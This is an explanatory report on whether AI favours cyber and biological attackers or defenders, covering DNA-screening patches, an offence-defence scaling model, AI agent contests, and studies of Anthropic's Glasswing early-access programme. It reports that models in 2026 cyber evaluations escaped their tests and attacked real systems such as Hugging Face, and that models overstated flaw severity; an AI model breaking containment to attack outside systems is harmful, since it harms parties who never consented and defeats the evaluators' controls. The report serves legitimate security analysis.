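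The researchers published the paper openly but released the data and code in tiers, according to how dangerous each item could be. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the restricted material. Scientists who want it must say who they are and what they will use it for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement before receiving the material. IBBIS may release material more widely once the danger has passed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the arrangement running.

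Microsoft is a large AI company, but this project didn't rely on a frontier model. It did rely on access to the defences it attacked, which required cooperation from the companies that owned them. Staff of two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, co-authored the paper, and outsiders could not have patched the screening tools alone.

The conditions were unusually good because only a few makers of screening software had to act, and they were not racing against active criminals. Twist's James Diggans told Science News that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. The scarcity of attempts gave the team time that software maintainers rarely have, but it also means nobody can count the attacks the patches have stopped.

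The advantage may not last. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, retested four patched tools and found them effective against widely used design software, though two needed an upgrade first. But they expect tools that look for resemblance to known threats to become less effective as design software improves. A better tool would predict what a sequence does, but none is ready for use. To know when the current tools are about to fail, the researchers will have to keep testing them against the best design software available, wherever it comes from.

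### When the search itself does harm

Finding attacks produces information that attackers want. Carlini and colleagues faced this problem when they wrote about Mythos Preview. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not describe them, and readers had little way of checking claims about them.

Anthropic partly solved this by publishing cryptographic hashes of its unpublished reports. A hash is a short string calculated from a document. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but anyone who later receives the document can repeat the calculation to confirm that the document has not changed. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document itself once disclosure is complete, and no later than 135 days after it reports the flaw. A matching hash would prove that the company had the report in April, but others could judge how serious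 the flaw was only after reading the report.

Tests can also cause harm directly. In 2026, during cyber evaluations at several developers, models reached real systems outside the tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. More than one case involved tests from the same contractor.

A cyber evaluation gives a model tools and a target and encourages it to attack. If the barrier between the test and the internet fails, the model may attack someone who never agreed to take part. Carlini and colleagues ran their flaw searches in containers cut off from the internet and other systems. Precautions like this matter more as models improve, because a weak model that gets out of a test does little damage.

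The incidents are evidence against the idea that moving attack finding to specialists makes it safe. Specialists should get better at running tests securely with daily practice, but if several developers buy tests from one specialist, the same mistake may affect them all. An outside evaluator is also another place from which a dangerous model could escape or be stolen, so it needs security close to the developer's. A small non-profit or consultancy may struggle to afford that.

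These risks are not a good reason to stop testing, because an untested model has the same abilities and customers will eventually connect it to real systems on purpose. But the number of attacks found is an incomplete measure of an evaluator's work, since it leaves out the harm the evaluator risked in finding them.

### Which tasks can be separated

Triage, the work of checking reported flaws and deciding which to fix first, is easy to separate from building capabilities. Anthropic hired outside security contractors to review Mythos Preview's reports before sending them to maintainers. The contractors needed to understand software, but they didn't need to build or even use the model that wrote the reports. In the 198 reports they had reviewed by April, they gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. This agreement suggests that AI could take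 over some of the work, though 198 reports is a small part of several thousand, and Anthropic sent the most serious ones to people first.

Patching can also be separated from building capabilities, and it may be the work that most needs extra people. Within about a month of testing, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, partly because Anthropic was checking reports before sending them. For example, if a model finds 1,000 flaws a month but reviewers can check only 200 and maintainers can fix only 50, a second group of maintainers would double the number fixed, while a model that finds twice as many flaws would not change it.

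Outside bodies can also screen orders for dangerous DNA and audit the screeners. The US standards agency NIST sent a set of DNA sequences to the makers of screening software without revealing which ones it considered dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly. The audit also usefully revealed that many of the disagreements came from different definitions of "dangerous". Outsiders can audit an AI model's safeguards in a similar way if the developer cooperates. Both staff and outsiders tried to break the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's later models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult but not impossible.

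Finding software flaws can be only partly separated from building capabilities. Opus 4.6 could rarely write a working exploit, but it found 112 bugs in Firefox, all of which turned out to be real. A team with an ordinary subscription could do much of that work. Yet Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that human reviewers and automated tests had missed for 16 years. Some flaws can presumably be found only with the newest model, and a team without it can't tell which ones they are.

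Testing the newest model's capabilities can't be separated from building them, because someone has to build the model before anyone can test it. Outside evaluators can do the testing, as AISI has shown, but the developer decides who gets access.

How much this matters depends on which attackers the defenders are preparing for. Defenders need tools about as good as the attackers' to stop today's attacks, and those may be a year behind the frontier, but they need the newest models now to prepare for next year's attacks. A halt that covered every developer would remove most of the need for the newest models, since attackers would get no new models either. If some developers carried on, defenders who had given up frontier access would learn what the next model could do when attackers used it against them.

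## Does more capable AI help attackers or defenders more?

Defenders need the newest models mainly because attackers will get them too. A tool that finds twice as many software flaws does so for whoever runs it, but the gains usually don't cancel out when both sides have it. In their 2019 paper on how the offence–defence balance scales, Garfinkel and Dafoe show why: who benefits from a better tool depends on how much the two sides could already find.

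### Attackers gain first, defenders later

In their model of a cyberattack, a program contains N flaws. The attacker spends effort A looking for them, the defender spends effort D, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so until one side has found every flaw, the expected number of usable flaws is A × (N − D)/N.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds each flaw with probability p. The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses, which number 100p(1 − p). If both sides' tools find a tenth of the flaws, the attacker has 9 usable flaws. If they find half, the attacker has 25. If they find nine tenths, the attacker has 9 again, and if they find every flaw, the attacker has none.

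When both sides find few flaws, they mostly find different ones, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. When both find almost every flaw, the attacker knows of very few that the defender doesn't. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and their model of ground warfare produces it too. An army that can guard only half a border leaves gaps where an invader can concentrate its forces. If both armies grow a little, the invader can push more troops through the gaps, but if both grow a lot, the defender can close them.

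Past the halfway point, each improvement in the tools helps the defender, but attacking can still take little effort for a long time. If the defender has found 90 of the 100 flaws, only one in ten of the attacker's discoveries is usable, so the attacker needs about 10 units of effort to find a usable one, while the defender has spent 90. Their efforts become roughly equal only when the defender has found 99. If a single flaw is enough to break into a system, attacking it therefore takes less effort than defending it until almost every flaw is gone.

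### Where the assumptions fail

In the model, the defender patches every flaw it finds. If it patches only a share r of them, the attacker is left with 100p(1 − rp) flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders patch all they find | If they patch 80% | If they patch 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 45 |
| 90% | 9 | 25.2 | 73.8 |
| 100% | 0 | 20 | 80 |

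The number of usable flaws peaks at p = 1/(2r). If defenders patch less than half of the flaws they find, that peak lies above 1, the highest value p can take, so better tools keep helping attackers however good they get. In practice, patching rates can be very low at first, as they were for the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found.

The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Withers (2025) describes most modern software as "dense" with vulnerabilities and thinks the supply in complex systems is effectively inexhaustible. If a program has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100, the attacker can use 99 of the flaws it finds, but if the program has only 100 flaws, the attacker can use none. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defensive searching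 achieves little because attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives the same result when both sides find only a small share of the flaws. AI could reduce the number of flaws per line of code while greatly increasing the number of lines, and Murphy and Stone decline to predict which effect will be larger.

The assumption that the two sides find flaws independently also favours the attacker. People who search by hand tend to find different flaws, but two sides that run similar AI tools may find many of the same ones. If their discoveries have a correlation of 0.4, the number of usable flaws at p = 0.5 falls from 25 to 15. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this overlap plausible for automated tools, and it seems more plausible now that a handful of companies supply most of the best models. However, the overlap helps defenders much less if they patch few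 of the flaws they find. If they patch only a fifth, the same correlation reduces the number of usable flaws from 45 to 43.

Garfinkel and Dafoe tested several changes to their assumptions, including correlated discoveries and diminishing returns on effort, and still found the same rise and fall. They did not claim to know how far along the curve any real program is. Researchers can't count undiscovered flaws, so they have to look for other evidence of which side AI is helping.

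### AI agents on both sides

The most direct evidence comes from *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), which reports 23 matches between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, an online platform for practising hacking. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws. Each team ran two agents at once, both using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. One agent attacked the opposing team's machine while the second tried to repair their own team's. The platform checked whether each machine's services were still running, so a team lost points if a repair broke one.

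The 23 matches gave 46 attack attempts and 46 defence attempts. Attackers broke in 13 times (28.3%), while defenders patched at least one flaw 25 times (54.3%). If the two rates were the same, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time. But a patch is not much use if it takes the service offline or the attacker gets in anyway, so Balassone and colleagues also tried stricter definitions of a successful defence.

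| What counts as a successful defence | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| It also kept all services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| It did both and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

Neither of the stricter rates differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%, but there were too few matches to conclude that attack and defence were equally hard. Under the strictest definition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a defence lead of about 4 percentage points to an attack lead of about 30.

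The owner of a machine might prefer to define defensive success more simply, as nobody breaking in. Attackers broke into 13 of the 46 machines, so by this definition the defense succeeded on the other 33, or 72%. Some of those 33 stayed secure only because the attacking agent was weak, since the most common result was a draw in which neither team captured anything and all services stayed up. The defensive success rate for the same matches can therefore be 15% or 72%, and neither figure is clear without saying what the defender was supposed to achieve.

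The conditions favoured defenders in some ways. The defending agent had an administrator's password and could change anything, while the attacking agent started with only a network address. No manager had to approve repairs. The short time limit also made long attacks difficult, and only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine. People sometimes had to redirect the agents when they went wrong. Two of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper ends with a call for defenders to adopt it.

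The model, Claude Sonnet 4, is also old. It came out in May 2025, well before Mythos Preview showed how quickly the ability to write exploits could improve. A repeat with current models could favour either side. The way the defenders failed may stay relevant for longer. They often broke services by changing settings that were not vulnerable, such as those for remote login. A similar mistake loses an attacker a few minutes, but a defender's mistake might leave a hospital without its patient records for a day.

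### Defenders who do not keep up

Both the scaling model and the contest include a defender who is trying to stop attacks, but Murphy and Stone think many organisations hardly try. In the British survey that found few businesses had a policy of updating promptly, only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires something in addition to a password, and only 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

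These organisations have survived largely because skilled attackers are scarce. Suppose an attack on a company costs $5,000 in expert time and has a one in ten chance of bringing in $20,000. It brings in $2,000 on average, which is less than it costs, so nobody bothers. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack makes an average profit of $1,500. The company has become worth attacking, even though its defences are no weaker and the attack is no more likely to succeed. Murphy and Stone expect AI to have this effect across much of the economy. They also expect it to let less skilled people carry out attacks and to make attackers harder to identify.

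Their main case is Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. On 6 March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a free tool for building websites, announced a serious vulnerability. The US government warned Equifax, whose staff patched most of its systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers broke in on 13 May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. Its internal auditors had warned years earlier that it needed automatic patching and an accurate list of its own equipment.

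Equifax already knew about the flaw, so better flaw-finding tools would not have helped it. Murphy and Stone acknowledge that an AI system that kept track of Equifax's machines might have helped. They also expect AI to become very good at spotting intruders, and they think AI review of new code will eventually favour defenders. But most of the code that organisations run already exists, and each organisation has to fit new monitoring tools to its own mixture of old and new systems. Faster patch-writing would help less than one might hope, because the longer delay usually comes after the software maker has finished the patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for vulnerabilities, says software makers fix 96.9% of the ones it reports before its deadline for publishing them.

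Sometimes customers can't end that delay themselves. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypts internet traffic. The fix was simple, and websites installed it quickly. But many industrial control systems and network devices had OpenSSL built in. Their owners had to wait weeks for the manufacturers to rebuild and test the products, and never got a fix if the manufacturer had gone out of business.

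Murphy and Stone's argument is a well-founded prediction more than a measurement, because their supporting cases predate the current generation of AI. They expected a dramatic increase in attacks. Google's finding that attackers exploited very few of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 doesn't refute this, because one flaw can be enough to break into thousands of companies. A better test would follow small and slow organisations over several years and record how often attackers got in.

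### Could AI stop favouring defenders?

In September 2025 Withers judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance. Defenders have too many machines and too much network traffic for people to watch, but AI can monitor all of it and respond to an intrusion in seconds. Companies can also pool what they learn about attacks, while most attackers have to work in secret. By 2018 up to 94% of the malicious programs that researchers discovered could alter their own code. This made lists of known threats much less useful, and defenders came to rely on machine learning to recognise malicious programs.

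Much of this evidence concerns older and narrower kinds of AI. Language models had a weaker record when Withers wrote. A senior security official at the US Department of Defense said in March 2024 that he was "not seeing too many" uses of AI in cybersecurity. A government pilot study that July found that AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools for detecting vulnerabilities, and that the improvement was sometimes negligible. Attackers had gained most from better-written phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. The scaling model doesn't cover these attacks because they don't need a software flaw.

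Withers describes three developments that could lead AI to help attackers more than defenders. One is the cost of running the best models. An ordinary vulnerability scanner costs almost nothing to run again, so a company can scan everything it owns. If a thorough AI search cost $1,000 per system, a company with 2,000 systems would pay $2 million to check them all, while an attacker could try 20 for $20,000. The price of any given level of AI performance has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, but the newest models remain expensive. They also do better the longer they run, as Mythos Preview did in the AI Security Institute's tests.

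This argument is weaker for shared software. If a million companies use the same program, its maker can pay for one thorough search for vulnerabilities and send everyone the fixes. The attacker's cost advantage is greatest against systems that an organisation built for itself, because no other defender has a reason to check them.

AI could also automate whole attacks. Hackers can do damage in seconds, but the most sophisticated operations take months to prepare. Withers thinks this helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. AI that could prepare an attack in hours would make cyberattacks far more useful to an army. It might be harder to detect, too. Human hackers usually have to stay in contact with the machines they have broken into, and defenders often catch them by spotting that traffic, but an AI system could work inside the network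 without outside contact.

When Withers wrote, models could perform only parts of a sophisticated attack. Since then, Mythos Preview has completed a long simulated attack from start to finish, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. Withers's second condition looks much closer to being met than it did in 2025, though neither case shows that AI can defeat a well-defended government or bank.

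The remaining development is greater reliability. An attacker can tolerate an AI system that fails nine times in ten or damages a few bystanders, but a defender who gives AI control of a power company's network can't. The broken services in Balassone and colleagues' contest are a small example of this problem. The attacker's advantage should shrink if models become more reliable, but cheaper automation would make attacks more dangerous even if models were perfectly reliable.

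Withers calls the outcome "not predetermined". He gives the dangers more space than the benefits because a shift towards attackers would do so much harm, and he says he doesn't necessarily think the evidence for such a shift is stronger.

### Software, encryption and living bodies

Defenders gain from growth on both sides only if they can eventually cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe use missile defence to show what happens when defenders can't. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, with an 80% chance of destroying it. On average, 2 of every 10 missiles get through. If both sides have ten times as many, 20 get through. Adding interceptors doesn't close off every path to the ship, partly because they would get in one another's way, so growth keeps helping the attacker.

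Software defenders could conceivably close every route of attack, because a program is finite and a patch removes a flaw from every machine that installs it. The developer can sometimes write and distribute a patch in days. People can also rewrite old programs, or formally verify small, important ones. Defenders can therefore realistically reach the point where better AI helps them, although slow organisations may take years to get there.

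Encryption starts out strongly favouring defenders. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so about 20 extra bits offset a computer that is a million times faster. More capable AI does little to change this if attackers simply try keys. It could matter much more if AI found a mathematical shortcut for breaking an encryption method, because every system that used the method would become weak at once. A patch fixed OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw, which was a programming mistake, but a broken encryption method needs a replacement that mathematicians trust and that works with everyone else's equipment.

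Replacing an encryption standard takes years. In 1998 campaigners built a machine that found a key for DES, a US government standard from the 1970s, in less than three days. The government did not withdraw the standard until 2005. NIST began choosing encryption methods to resist quantum computers in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, and organisations are still adopting them. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them once they can break the encryption. Switching to a stronger method later does not protect those messages, so the stronger method has to be in use before they are sent.

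For biology, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attack currently has the advantage and that AI may increase it. The evidence is thin, but a comparison with software supports this cautious judgement. A vaccine can't be sent to a billion people over the internet, as a software patch can. Scientists published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, but Britain did not authorise its first vaccine until December, even with an unprecedented effort. AI might speed up vaccine design, but that was already one of the quickest steps, and trials, manufacturing and vaccination took most of the time.

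Attackers face physical obstacles too. Murphy and Stone point out that someone can launch a cyberattack from a laptop, but making a biological weapon requires a laboratory. A design that looks dangerous on a computer may also fail in a test tube, as many of the redesigned proteins did in Ikonomova and colleagues' experiments. These obstacles give defenders places to intervene that cyberattacks don't, such as the companies that manufacture DNA.

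Defenders can't prepare a vaccine against every possible pathogen, but they can stop an epidemic without blocking every infection. Suppose each infected person would infect 2.5 others. If filtering the air prevents 40% of infections, that number falls to 1.5 and the disease still spreads. If early detection lets people isolate in time to prevent 40% of the remaining infections, it falls to 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. Air filters work against many airborne diseases, including ones that nobody has identified, but installing them in millions of buildings is slow and expensive. A developer that wants to help biological defence may therefore do more good by paying for filters and detectors than by training a model that designs vaccines slightly faster.

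### Is the balance a useful idea?

Some sceptics doubt that AI will change the balance between attack and defence much, because new technology rarely does. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither taken over the internet nor disappeared. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no visible increase in biological attacks. The share of people who died in wars varied widely from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to aircraft. The sceptics suggest that the balance rarely changes because attackers have to defend themselves too. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a criminal hacker has to protect his own computers.

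The war figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Cannon made many castles obsolete, and machine guns later gave the advantage back to defenders, so the balance has clearly moved in particular kinds of fighting. But war deaths also depend on politics, medicine and how governments respond to new weapons. If attacking costs half as much and every country doubles its spending on defence, deaths may stay the same while everyone pays more for safety. Cheap genome reading is not a good test either, since reading DNA is much easier than building a working virus.

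The idea that attackers also have to defend themselves fits governments better than individuals. Someone who plans to kill strangers and die in the attempt has nothing to protect, and modern firearms and explosives let such a person kill far more people than a sword did. Murphy and Stone offer another explanation for the long period of stability in computer security: there were too few skilled attackers to exploit all the weak targets. If they are right, the past is a poor guide, because AI removes that shortage. Sceptics can still reasonably place the burden of proof on people who predict that a technology will transform the balance. Such predictions are common, and Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that they have a bad record, but think they are more reliable when a technology provides more of something familiar, such as flaw-finding, than when it creates a new form of attack.

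Even a correct forecast of the balance between attack and defence would not be enough to predict how much harm will follow. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large armies and fight large wars. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be smaller, quicker and less damaging. A policy that shifted the balance part of the way towards defence could therefore make the world worse off. This result may not apply to engineered diseases, which don't stop spreading when one side surrenders, or to criminals, who don't weigh the risk of retaliation as states do when choosing targets.

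Critics have also complained for decades that nobody can measure the offense-defense balance. Glaser and Kaufmann replied in 1998 that the critics exaggerated the difficulty. Balassone and colleagues' contest suggests that the balance can be measured, but that the result depends heavily on how success is defined, even in a 15-minute match with identical machines.

Comparing costs is still useful for a particular attack on a particular kind of defender, because it can show which kind of help would do the most good. In the earlier example of a program with 100 flaws, if each side finds half of them and defenders patch a fifth of what they find, attackers have 45 usable flaws. A better tool that lets both sides find 60% would raise that number to 52.8. Giving the tool only to defenders would reduce it to 44, while doubling the share they patch, without the new tool, would reduce it to 40. If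 defenders instead patch everything they find, attackers start with 25 usable flaws. Sharing the tool would reduce that number to 24, and giving it only to defenders would reduce it to 20.

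## Does giving defenders early access work?

In the scaling model, giving only defenders a better tool does little good if they leave most of the flaws it finds unpatched. Anthropic began trying early access on real software with Project Glasswing in April 2026, and OpenAI followed in May with a programme called Daybreak. Both are meant to let vetted defenders repair the worst flaws before attackers have similar tools.

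### How a trusted-access programme works

The developer first decides who can join. Glasswing had twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. All twelve are headquartered in the United States, and Mosk notes that they are among the largest producers of the software and network equipment that other firms depend on. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, but did not name them. Its terms exclude companies controlled from China or Russia.

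Members must keep to permitted uses. The launch partners could use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software. A developer can enforce such terms if members use the model through a service instead of downloading it, because the developer can monitor requests and close the accounts of members who break the rules. Anthropic offered members up to $100 million in credits for running the model, and pledged another $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

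Access comes in tiers, and members of a programme like Glasswing get the most capable model. Below them, both Anthropic and OpenAI offer vetted security professionals versions of their public models with fewer restrictions on cyber work. Everyone else gets versions that restrict high-risk uses. A developer can also share what its model finds without giving access to the model. On 8 October Anthropic launched a scanner for open-source projects, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes as a self-service tool. Maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves.

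The last step is to give more people access. IBM joined Glasswing in May, about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries followed on 2 June, and by October Anthropic had reorganised the programme into tiers. Each expansion helps more defenders, but it also adds people who could misuse the model or lose control of an account.

### More flaws found

Mosk's study, published in November 2026, is the most careful test of Glasswing so far. It compares 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. Chinese firms could never join, and many make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems.

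For each firm and month, Mosk counted the vulnerabilities that became public, N, and took log(1 + N). He used logarithms to compare percentage growth, because the Glasswing firms are much larger, and added 1 to keep the months with no disclosures. He then removed each firm's usual level and any change common to all firms in the same month. This method, called difference-in-differences, measures how much faster the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew than other firms' after the Glasswing firms got access.

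The result was 0.784. Since exp(0.784) is about 2.19, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more vulnerabilities than they would have if they had kept pace with the Chinese firms. For a firm that had disclosed 29 a month, that is about 36 more a month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws increased most, to about two and a half times their earlier level, so the firms weren't just disclosing minor flaws. When Mosk repeated the analysis with a false launch date one year earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should.

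The median time between reserving a public identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the firms were publishing new discoveries rather than clearing out old reports.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison group. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the estimate up to May 2026 is only about 40% and much less certain. Some of those firms may have been among the organisations that Anthropic didn't name, which would hide part of the effect. They could also use good American models that were closed to Chinese firms. The 120% figure therefore better reflects the value of Mythos over what Chinese firms had than its value over the best public tools.

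Staff at the average Glasswing firm found about 4 of its published flaws per month before the launch and 32 per month afterwards, which is strong evidence that Mythos helped. But the extra flaws they found account for only about a third of the total rise. Reports from outsiders, who had no access to Mythos, roughly tripled, and most of the increase came from people who had not been credited with finding a flaw in 2024. Better public tools, or more people looking for flaws, probably explain some of the growth.

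Most of the established researchers who moved away from Glasswing firms' code had never found many flaws in it. For the 981 researchers who had done more than half their 2024 work on that code, the drop in reports amounts to about one flaw every two years. Their numbers had also been falling slowly during 2025, so Mosk thinks part of the decline may have other causes.

### Were the repairs any slower?

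If finding flaws became easier while people still had to fix them by hand, repairs should have slowed. Mosk checked this using records from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers, reports them to the software's maker and records the dates of the report and the fix. The Glasswing firms' repair times did not rise relative to those of other makers. The data are precise enough to rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%.

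He also looked at Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu, which package other people's software and pass fixes on to users. Their security teams had no access to Mythos. After a flaw in a Glasswing firm's software became public, the distributions still took a median of one day to ship a fix.

One of the cases that took longer than the median was serious. In October a researcher at Anthropic reported a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that outsiders could exploit without logging in. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the kernel's developers had released fixes by mid-month, but Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their systems as vulnerable on 31 October. One researcher counted about 2.1 million servers that might be exposed and saw signs that somebody was already looking for them.

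### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. In the study's most striking result, that share fell afterwards by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms, or about two thirds of its earlier level.

A share can fall because attackers exploit fewer flaws or because firms disclose more. Suppose the firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them:

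| Case | Flaws disclosed | Exploited within a month | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 120% more disclosed, same number exploited | 2,200 | 14 | 0.6% |
| 120% more disclosed, extra flaws exploited at the old rate | 2,200 | 31 | 1.4% |
| Same number disclosed, fewer exploited | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |

The second and fourth rows have almost the same value in the last column, but customers suffer fewer attacks only in the fourth. Mosk's data match the second row, because the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. In the illustration, the extra disclosures alone lower the share by almost 0.8 points, which is most of the measured fall.

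Mosk reaches the same conclusion. He attributes the lower share to dilution and calls the decline suggestive, not established. Whether the decline is statistically significant also depends on the comparison group and the period. It is significant over one month but not three when the comparison is with the Chinese firms, and over three months but not one when it is with the large non-Chinese firms.

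The finding is still informative, because the outcome in the third row was possible. More than doubling the number of disclosures might have given attackers twice as many useful targets. A standard scoring system rated the new flaws just as likely to be exploited as the old ones, and the number with public exploit code rose roughly in line with disclosures, relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Yet attackers did not exploit more flaws. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable flaws. If so, this protection could weaken as AI gives them more capacity.

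The study doesn't show that Mythos stopped any attacks. Mosk writes in the abstract that AI helped defenders "find and fix more flaws before attackers exploited them". This is true of the added flaws almost by definition, because someone who finds a flaw by reading code has usually found it before an attack. Defenders gain only if attackers would otherwise have found the flaw later. If so, the number of zero-days should eventually fall, but so far it hasn't.

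Six months may be too short to see a fall in the number of exploited flaws. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, and attackers had probably prepared most of the recent ones before April. Mosk can rule out a doubling but not a moderate change in either direction. The dates show when someone reported an attack, which may be long after it began. The Glasswing firms' own teams also detect some of the attacks, and Mosk can't see whether customers installed the fixes.

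Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, also found that attacks have not grown with disclosures. He told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) in August that far more vulnerabilities were being published than a year before, but the number exploited was not growing. His evidence and Mosk's are only partly independent, because Mosk relies partly on VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws.

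### 217 fixes or 629?

Garrity thinks Glasswing has largely failed. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he compares 37,966 reported findings with 217 fixes, which is fewer than one fix per 170 findings. His figures come from Anthropic's public records of the flaws its models found in open-source software.

Anthropic (2026) publishes the same total on its disclosure dashboard, along with the stages between finding a flaw and fixing it. The figures are the company's own, as of 2 November 2026:

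| Stage | Findings | What the number includes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before anyone checks it |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | About 17% of the candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Also duplicates of known bugs and bugs that maintainers won't fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after review and 3,225 without it |
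| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | Reports that got a reply |
| Patched | 629 | Fixes that maintainers have released |

Most of the candidates don't yet count as failures to patch, because nobody outside Anthropic has checked them and maintainers haven't been told about them. The 629 patches amount to about 12% of the 5,087 findings that maintainers have received. That is still low, but it is about 20 times Garrity's rate.

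The two counts of fixes also come from different sources. The dashboard's count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The count of 217 covers entries marked "fixed" in the ledger, a public list with one entry per finding. Anthropic withholds each entry's project and type of flaw until the disclosure window closes, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Some patched flaws may therefore still be marked "disclosed", which would account for the other 412, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

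The dashboard and the ledger have differed from the start. On 22 May the dashboard listed 97 patched flaws out of 1,596 reported, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list. In June, Garrity found only 27 marked as fixed in the ledger (*Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). He later found that just 15 more fixes appeared there between September and November, probably because the ledger was slow to be updated as well as because repairs were slow. On the dashboard, the number of patched flaws rose by about 100 a month between May and November, while the number reported rose by more than 600 a month, so the backlog is real and growing on either count.

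Garrity also misreads the duplicates. In the ledger, a "duplicate" is a bug that Anthropic listed twice. Garrity takes the increase in duplicates, from almost none in September to about 1,650 in November, as proof that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. The duplicates are a sign of careless bookkeeping, and Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering them, but they don't show whether anyone else found the same bugs.

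His argument about accuracy is better supported. Anthropic reports a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, but this covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and most of the reports that reached maintainers had no such review. Anthropic's models also overstate the severity of flaws. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis by a small German website, quotes VulnCheck figures in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

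VulnCheck has separately found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of this year's total, and attackers have exploited only two. Garrity concludes that the danger was overstated. But if a programme found flaws early and got them fixed, few of those flaws would be exploited either, so the figure doesn't show whether Glasswing works.

KIberblick points out that neither count includes what Microsoft, Cisco and the other partners find in their own products. Mosk studied those products. The two analyses mostly cover different software, so they conflict less than their headlines suggest.

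### What it is like to receive the reports

curl is a free program for transferring data that, by one estimate, runs in 30 billion installations. A small team maintains it under its founder, Daniel Stenberg, who has been both one of Glasswing's sharpest critics and a beneficiary of AI searches.

Stenberg's first experience with Mythos was poor. He signed a contract for access, but after weeks without receiving it, he had somebody else run the search for him. The model's output included five findings labeled as confirmed. After hours of checking, the curl team was left with one low-severity flaw. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the excitement had been "primarily marketing" and saw no sign that Mythos did noticeably better than earlier tools.

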